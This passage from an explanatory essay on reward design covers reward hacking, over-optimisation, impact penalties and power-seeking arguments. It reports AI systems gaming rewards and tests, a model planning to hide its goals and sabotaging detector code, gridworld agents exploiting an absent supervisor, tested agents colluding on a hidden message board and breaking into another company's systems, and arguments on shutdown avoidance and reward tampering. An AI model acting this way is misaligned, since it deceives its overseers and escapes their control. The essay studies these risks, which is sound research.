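These conditions are enough to give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. They are also enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history, since each step can earn the change in utility it causes. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Adding the same first step $t$ to two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Then

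$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history with the extra step at the start. Under their interpretation of the hypothesis, a suitable Markov reward exists exactly when all five conditions hold.

The two-machine rule breaks the fifth condition. After a first test on A, the robot should use B next, and after a first test on B, it should use A. Multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but can't reverse it.

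A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose the company wants the highest average strength with an average cost of at most £100 per frame. Alloy P has a strength of 550 and costs £90, while Q has a strength of 600 and costs £120. The company chooses P because Q is over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each frame uses the chosen alloy or a cheap one with a strength of 400 and a cost of £50. The averages are 475 and £70 with P, and 500 and £85 with Q. Both are within the limit, so the company should now choose Q, even though P and Q were each mixed with the same cheap alloy.

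People may also reject some of these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the reward hypothesis rules out goals that can't be compared with each other. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that a biological drive is often a minimum to satisfy, and that maximising the expected value of a scalar reward can't represent such a minimum. That claim seems too strong for simple cases, since an engineer can give a reward of 1 if an alloy reaches 600 megapascals and 0 otherwise. But a system that maximises this reward will keep working to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, even if 99% would have satisfied the engineer.

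In practice, I think these limits are a smaller problem than choosing the numbers. Adding memory to the state fixes many of the counterexamples, but the bicycle maker still has to decide how much strength to give up for a lighter frame.

### What the specification leaves out

The 600-megapascal target doesn't cover poisonous fumes, wasted metal or broken equipment, and nobody could list every possible kind of damage. Impact penalties are meant to cover the rest by making the system pay for changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

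$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the new state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a laboratory robot gets a reward of 10 for making an alloy, plus 0.1 for the time it saves if it takes a shortcut that breaks a glass beaker. Melting the metal and breaking the beaker are both irreversible. If the penalty for each is 1, the robot goes around the beaker but still melts the metal. If the penalty for each is 20, the robot does nothing.

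Using the starting state as the baseline can create a new problem, because it gives the system a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated grid worlds, the system takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

Another baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing from the start. In a second grid world, the system earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. It collects the reward, then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step. They also look ahead from both resulting states to catch delayed damage, such as a vase that will break several steps later.

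The measure $d$ matters too. One option is to check whether the system can still return to the baseline. Breaking one beaker makes this impossible, so the penalty reaches its maximum and breaking a second adds nothing. Relative reachability instead measures the fraction of possible states the system can no longer reach. With two intact beakers there are four states, since each beaker can be whole or broken. Breaking one makes two of the four unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for 0.75. This is an improvement, but each break still adds less than the one before. With ten beakers, breaking the tenth would add only about 0.001.

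A related measure, attainable utility, is based on how an action changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. In the grid worlds, both this measure and relative reachability avoided the problems above when combined with the step-by-step baseline. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim this is a complete solution.

Relative reachability is also hard to compute in larger environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that a simple method has to estimate reachability between every pair of states, or a trillion pairs for a million states. The paper reports that attainable utility can work with one learned auxiliary goal, which discouraged side effects in more complex simulations.

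But an impact penalty doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The form of attainable utility that Krakovna and colleagues describe penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The bicycle maker wants to change some things, and someone still has to choose $\beta$ so that the useful changes are worth the penalty. The power-seeking paper also describes another approach, which is to look for clues to what people care about. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over.

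### Letting the user guide the reward

Silver and Sutton suggest that users could state a broad aim and a learned network could determine what to measure. The network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment, and output a single reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. For a stronger material, it could use tensile strength and stiffness from a simulator.

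Training would happen at two levels. The system would learn to increase the measured quantities, and the user's satisfaction would adjust how the network selects and combines them. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning. If the first alloys were strong but cracked in winter, the bicycle maker could complain, and the network could give more weight to toughness in the cold. Silver and Sutton expect such feedback to correct many mistakes, as long as people notice them in time.

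This is an untested sketch. It lets the user specify less at the start, but the network still has to learn from limited feedback which measurements matter. It also can't reward toughness in the cold unless somebody measures that toughness.

### Tasks without a checker

Some requests have no outcome that a program can check. The bicycle maker might ask a language model which alloy to develop over the next ten years, and a good answer would depend on costs, risks and the company's plans.

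A rubric reward replaces the verifier with a checklist. An expert or a language model writes the criteria, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. Suppose a report earns 3 points for giving measured strengths, 2 for discussing corrosion and 1 for estimating the cost. A report that gives measured strengths and estimates the cost, but doesn't discuss corrosion, earns 4 of 6 points, or a reward of 0.67. The checklist makes a vague judgement more specific, but a report might earn the corrosion points for a discussion that is wrong, and it earns nothing for a good point that isn't on the list.

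*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers another approach, which rewards a model based on the probability it assigns to a reference answer after writing its chain of thought. There is no need to judge whether a differently worded answer is equivalent. But a person still has to supply a good answer, so the method is partly imitation.

Using the probability itself as the reward works badly if the reference answer starts out very unlikely, because the reward is then almost zero whatever the model writes. If the answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 50% chance, its total probability is about $10^{-60}$. A chain of thought that makes the answer 100 times more likely barely changes this reward, but it raises the natural logarithm of the probability by 4.6, which is a large enough change to train on.

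Other methods need neither a checker nor a reference. Some reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, which doesn't work for requests that have no single answer. Others reward it for being certain. These methods can be applied to any request, but certainty doesn't show that the answer is good.

In *SARL*, Wang and colleagues also tested their reward for well-connected reasoning on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, planning and advice. They report average gains of 30.4% with GRPO and 34.6% with PPO on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. These gains were larger than those from the earlier label-free methods they tested and from a method trained on preferences. However, language models judge WildBench answers, so the gains show that a model rated the answers higher, which may not mean that the advice would work.

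## What happens when the measured outcome is not the intended one?

Training can raise a judge's ratings of a language model's advice without improving the advice. The rating is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what people want. Researchers call the thing people want the true reward, although usually nobody can write it down. The proxy and the true reward often rise together at first, but with more training or search, the proxy can keep rising while the true reward falls.

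The best-known case comes from a boat-racing video game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, described a system that was supposed to finish laps quickly but earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from 1998 in which a program earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to its goal, and circled the goal without ever reaching it.

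### Defining reward hacking

So far, reward hacking has meant earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that doesn't mention intentions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the system could adopt two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

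$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

That is, one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values two clean rooms more than one, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because the one uncounted room is worth no more to the owner than any room the proxy counts.

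That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day averages 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy again favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if a system can use any action probabilities, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. The result still holds when only policies close to the highest proxy score are considered.

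A useful unhackable proxy usually exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this second theorem, which originally allowed a list of just two policies. If one of the two is truly better, any proxy that ranks them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. In any case, a large neural network can represent far too many policies for a developer to list.

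The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It makes a dishwashing robot's reward hackable partly because the reward gives no credit for solving climate change, something the robot would never do. Almost every practical proxy is hackable in this sense, but training won't necessarily find the flaw. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward for the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

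### Why stronger search finds more flaws

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers happen to trigger a flaw in the scorer that gives them the top score. Someone who keeps the best-scoring of 10 answers will pick one of these about 0.1% of the time. This rises to about 10% with 1,000 answers and 63% with 10,000. An engineer who tests the scorer on a few hundred answers will probably miss the flaw. RL can make the problem worse, because a single attempt that triggers the flaw gets a large advantage, and training then makes similar attempts more common. AlphaEvolve's exploits of loose evaluators show that selection can cause the problem even without training.

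*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the problem as compression. A scorer turns many different behaviours into one number, so a valid proof and an invented argument may get the same score. Strong optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. Verifiers that check only the final answer have the same weakness, because a correct guess with made-up reasoning scores as high as a sound solution.

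Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared several kinds of search on the same problems. They took 32 real regulations that had once contained loopholes, removed the later fixes, and built a simulation of each. A language model proposed strategies and earned reward for good results under the rules, with no instruction to look for loopholes. The methods had the same number of attempts:

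| Method | Known loopholes found (%) | Strategies that matched a known loophole (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 53.75 | 84.34 |
| Repeated prompting, with no training | 42.81 | 79.32 |
| Evolving a pool of strategies | 53.44 | 78.73 |
| RL | 61.25 | 90.85 |

RL found the most loopholes, though its lead over independent attempts was only 7.5 points. Because the model may have read about some of these loopholes before, Liu and colleagues added 40 invented settings, half of them in fictional worlds. In these settings, RL also produced the largest share of strategies that matched no planted loophole. A second language model ran the simulations and judged whether strategies matched the planted loopholes. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 93 of 100 matches. However, a strategy that works in its simulation might not work in a real institution.

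### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring true reward accurately takes a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models and measured the true reward with the gold model. They did this with RL and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the small model scores highest.

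One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the small model scored highest was a sponge. Among 100, it was a confused sentence about a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 for the first to 0.90 for the second, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered with 30,000 answers, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

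The curves depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the new policy's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each answer than the old one did. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score is about

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

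Here $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's flaws take over. Each method has its own values.

The RL curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, is zero, which is at $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $\ln d = 1.5$, or $d = 4.48$, and the gold score there is $4.48 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 1.5) = 1.79$.

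| Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 0 |
| 15 | −1.25 |

Between distances of 4.48 and 12.2, further training makes the answers worse, but they remain better than the starting policy's. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, hacking begins only after 12.2, although a developer would want to stop much earlier.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Under the same formula, the score would fall back to zero at about 200 billion answers. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting policy because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. RL can move much further because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

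Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error, and the reward and the error have equal variance, then only half of any improvement in the proxy is real. But the true reward still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can't explain why gold scores fall. The second explanation, which they think is the main cause of the fall, is that optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

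Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$. In the example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak from 1.79 to 3.09. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. When the researchers increased the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, optimization improved its gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same distance.

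Collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model should also delay the fall. If the policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra $\beta d \ln k$. At the peak in the example, four stages would add 2.48. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear law for the effect of more preference data. Gao and colleagues also used a language model as their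 gold model, so their experiment doesn't measure the gap between what human raters choose and what people really want.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward can also fail because it treats a means to the goal as the goal itself. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. If the person only wants to be healthy, a system that treats eating vegetables as the goal will keep serving them, even though a healthier ice cream would suit that person better.

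Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that a small mistake of this kind can have severe effects. The example is a simplified version of an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion, first briefly and then for longer. While the therapist waits, there is a 1% chance at each step that a patient arrives. The therapist then gives the patient a short exercise and can either repeat it or move on to the cure. After a cure, it waits for the next patient.

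| State | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Short exercise | −1 | 5 |
| Cure | 100 | 100 |

A therapist that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, then one on the exercise and one on the cure. Its average true reward is $(100 - 1)/102 = 0.97$ per step. Under the mistaken reward, moving on earns $(100 + 5)/102 = 1.03$ per step, while repeating the exercise forever earns 5 per step. The therapist that maximises the mistaken reward therefore never cures anyone, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

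A much smaller mistake would have the same effect, since any reward for the exercise above 0.99, about a hundredth of the reward for the cure, is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example, rewarding a means as if it were an end, however slightly, leads to the worst result if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough. The danger arises when the system can repeat the means but can rarely revisit the end.

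Learning rewards from human choices can cause this mistake, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen next, while the usual method assumes they judge only what they see. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward learned from human feedback gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained system stayed there indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though. Designers can also use rewards for progress that penalise lost progress.

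### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

Training a model on tasks it can cheat on may also affect how it behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models, choosing tasks known to be vulnerable to cheating.

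The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to programming rewards. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and its private reasoning included plans to appear to share its developers' goals while hiding other goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, this kind of reasoning appeared in about half of its responses. In another test, they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

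After ordinary safety training with chat-style requests, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that the hack was permitted worked much better. The wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts. The researchers think the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission weakened this association.

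The set-up made hacking more likely than it would be in normal training, because the researchers supplied the methods and chose vulnerable tasks. But the model earned its reward by much the same cheating with and without permission, so the effect of permission shows that the wider misbehaviour depended on what the cheating meant in context as well as on the reward. Permission doesn't solve the original problem, since a program that passes its tests only because the model cheated still doesn't work.

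### Language-model agents in small worlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds for language models. In these small simulated environments from 2017, an agent moves around a grid of squares. Some environments have a visible reward that differs from a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. In one called Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square. The visible reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes the penalty.

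Without any training on these tasks, all four large models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. The researchers then trained smaller models with RL on the visible reward. Before training, these models did badly on both measures, with no comparable gap. Training created the gap, with two of three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model reaching a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10.

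Another environment, a boat race, gives visible reward for stepping onto arrow squares in the right direction, while a hidden score measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, collecting the same reward repeatedly. The larger models trained with RL did much the same, reaching a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

But the boat race doesn't show that the proxy favoured cheating, because an untrained Qwen model earned more visible reward by completing laps (24.1) than GPT-5-mini did by looping (9.4). The best possible visible reward was about 50, so the looping models were stuck on a mediocre strategy, and a better search for the same reward could have led them to race properly. Absent Supervisor is a clearer case of a wrong reward, because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent.

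Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves, and rewarding more varied choices. None of these stopped the hacking. The instructions didn't state the goal of each game, so confusion could explain part of the gap. Telling one large model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the maximum. Another test measured whether models accept being switched off. One model did well, but this was because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect.

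### Cheating in larger evaluations

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. In a June 2026 post, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it didn't treat the results as robust.

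Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails the other 35. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65% and the horizon is longer than eight hours. Excluding the 25 cheating attempts gives a rate of 53%. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

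A much more serious incident happened a few weeks later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

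An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the attack resembles reward hacking more than ordinary theft, because the agents shifted their attention from the task to how it was scored.

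It is still unclear how much training contributed. An evaluation normally leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so any interest the agents had in scorers probably predated it. RL on scored tasks could have produced that interest, and in Anthropic's experiment such training changed behaviour far beyond the rewarded tasks. But the agents could also have learned about gaming tests from human text, and instructions to do well in the evaluation could have been enough to prompt the behaviour. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its RL training, which was a reasonable precaution but doesn't show that RL caused the attack. Running the same evaluation on the same model before and after RL, in a properly sealed environment, would test this directly.

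### Can developers patch the hacks?

The main reply to these worries is that developers find hacks and fix them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known examples are harmless and that changing the objective usually solves the problem. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers could usually avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. A simple rule completely stopped the first attack on KataGo, and a check for missing transactions would have stopped the database scheduler from skipping nearly all its work.

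Developers can also try to make training itself less likely to find hacks. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, briefly trained a model on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters changed. During RL, they allowed updates only along those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems that contained a deliberate loophole, and measured the true reward with the loophole removed:

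| Method | Highest true reward | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.00 |
| Best earlier method tested | 0.525 | 0.00 |
| Restricted updates, one direction | 0.522 | 0.514 |
| Restricted updates, ten directions | 0.541 | 0.510 |

The improvement is large, but Deng and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They tested one small model on one kind of task, and allowing more directions made it easier for the model to find the loophole later. The method also needs clean examples that point in the right direction, which developers may not have for a task that nobody knows how to do.

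When one loophole is closed, a model can learn to exploit another. Liu and colleagues added a new rule to their simulated institutions after every successful exploit, but the model moved on to subtler loopholes and the process did not stabilize. Patches written by language models often closed only the most obvious form of a loophole. The experiment encouraged this escalation by giving extra reward to strategies that beat the previous best. A company or regulator could use such a system to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Some of the loopholes the model found were still open in the real world, although reforms had been proposed to close them.

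A fix that relies on detecting cheating may also teach a model to hide it. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts, obviously in 90 and subtly in 10, and a detector catches only the obvious cases. Training against the detector removes the obvious cheating but still rewards the subtle kind, so the measured rate falls to zero while subtle cheating may become more common. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions could have the same effect. The Anthropic model that behaved well in chat but not as an agent shows that a fix can hide a problem from the usual tests even if the model isn't trying to conceal it.

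Novel tasks are harder still, because developers can only patch a hack they recognise. When an AI therapist keeps repeating one exercise, its provider can remove the reward for that exercise, though the system may then settle on another intermediate step. But if a system designs a material or runs an experiment that nobody fully understands, developers may not know what a bad solution looks like.

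Marklund and colleagues (2026) argue that a mismatch between the measured and intended outcomes becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acts at random will probably never get a change accepted, so it does little harm. A far more capable agent that maximises a flawed measure of reliability could reach extreme outcomes that happen to score highly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to specify a safe objective.

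The proof by Marklund and colleagues assumes a fixed objective and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for that objective. In practice, developers revise their objectives, and the looping boats show that real systems often fail to find the best-scoring strategy. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about very capable systems with little supervision than as a description of current training. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. This is similar to stopping at the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, but Gao and colleagues could locate that peak only because they had a gold model to measure the true reward.

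## Does outcome training produce systems with dangerous goals?

A system that hacks its reward may do nothing worse than collect points in a way nobody wanted. Many researchers worry more about a capable system that resists shutdown or takes control of resources because this helps it reach its goal. The argument for this worry combines three claims:

- Survival and power are useful for most goals.
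- Training gives systems goals, so that they look for another way to reach a result when the usual way fails.
- The goals that systems learn can differ from the ones their developers rewarded.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. AlphaZero, for example, finds many different ways to win at chess, but it considers only chess moves, so its goal gives it no reason to resist being shut down.

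### Are survival and power useful for most goals?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Money, for example, helps with almost any plan, good or bad. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the claim mathematically.

A small decision tree shows the idea. A system can either shut down or keep running. If it keeps running, it can choose among three end states, A, B and C.

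```
start ── shut down
      └─ keep running ── A
                      ├─ B
                      └─ C
```

The system stays in its end state forever, so a policy that maximises long-run average reward picks the end state with the highest reward. If the rewards of the four end states are independent random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is one of the four, so the optimal policy avoids it three quarters of the time.

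The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 9, and A, B and C, the outcomes reachable by staying on, have rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Shutdown is best, but swapping its reward with that of any other outcome makes staying on better. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four rewards, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the long-run options on one branch include a copy of those on another, at least as many arrangements of any reward function favour the first branch as favour the second.

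They define the power of a state as how well the best policy can do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest return achievable under the reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the system can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one random draw. The state just after the choice to keep running has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

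In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem assumes that the policy is optimal, that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the system knows which state it is in. The shutdown result also assumes that only the long-run average reward matters. If only the next reward mattered, the system in the tree would compare shutdown with a single state, and each would be better half the time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) reports that later work extends the argument to trained policies that aren't optimal, though under its own simplifying assumptions.

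The word "most" is harder to interpret, because the theorem counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, and developers don't choose rewards at random. A developer who gives a robot a high reward for stopping on request has chosen from the quarter of cases in which shutdown is best. Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, though they acknowledge that developers try to specify good ones.

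The count also depends on how someone describes the options. If the tree for the same machine listed three kinds of shutdown, each with its own random reward, only half of the optimal policies would avoid shutting down.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the wider claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025). He imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it would be likely to favour if it were rational. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more options later. He didn't find a general bias towards the other behaviours usually predicted, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Agents with different goals may also need quite different means. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias towards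 keeping one's desires. They argue that an agent isn't irrational when it abandons a goal, because it hasn't failed to pursue any goal it still has.

These criticisms weaken the inference from a claim about most goals to a claim about the system we build, but they don't show that a particular goal is safe. A program whose only goal is to keep a website online for ten years would do worse if someone switched it off in the second year, and this doesn't depend on assuming that goals are chosen at random. The program would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown, but that reason could be too weak to matter, or the program might have no means of acting on it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when such policies would take power from others.

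### Does a system learn to want reward?

The power-seeking theorem assumes a policy that is optimal for some reward. It does not show whether training produces a system that pursues any goal, or whether such a system would pursue the reward itself.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to take control of its reward. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The argument then goes as follows:

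1. The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. The reward could be the number on the box, or it could be the number the camera sees.
2. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera.
3. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that what the camera sees is what counts, and it has a reason to keep the card there.
4. People might remove the card, so the agent also has a reason to stop them. It can always spend more resources on making its control a little more secure.

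Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent expects to run for another 1,000 steps. If the box determines the reward, the agent loses almost nothing by covering the camera with the card for one step. If the camera determines it, the card raises the reward by 0.4 per step, or up to 400 in total. Even an agent that thought there was only a 1% chance that the camera determines the reward would expect to gain about 4 units of reward from the test.

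Cohen and colleagues' conclusion follows only if all their stated assumptions hold. The agent has to plan rationally for future reward, think of both explanations, and have no strong built-in preference for the box. It also has to lose little by running the test and be capable enough to win a conflict with people.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, disputed that a trained system plans for reward at all. In his view, reward is a signal that changes a system's parameters and need not become one of its goals. Suppose a supervisor presses a button each time a robot puts litter in a bin, and each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to the litter and then to the bin. If the robot never pressed the button itself, training never strengthened button-pressing. The robot might learn to care about litter or clean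 floors, or to repeat a set of movements.

A capable robot could understand how the button works and still leave it alone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning in brains and machines, compares this to how people treat addictive drugs. Many people avoid a drug because they know it would feel very good. They judge the plan to take it by what they care about now. Once they have tried the drug, their preferences may change. A robot that presses the button once, by accident or out of curiosity, could change in the same way.

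How well each argument applies depends on the system's design. A planner like MuZero chooses its actions using a network that predicts reward, so it is close to the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe. A language model trained with GRPO has no separate reward prediction, but it was trained on a great deal of human writing about reward and reinforcement learning. It could therefore recognise that its outputs are being scored in training, even if it had never interfered with the scoring system.

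*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four test games with hidden loopholes, one of which let the model tamper with its own reward. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to look for them. This fits both positions, because Turner also expects training to strengthen tampering once a system has tried it and been rewarded. A better test would offer a trained model a way to raise its score that it had never used and that required giving up the task. A sufficiently capable model would take it if Cohen and colleagues are right, but a model that had learned to care about the task would refuse.

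### When a system learns the wrong goal

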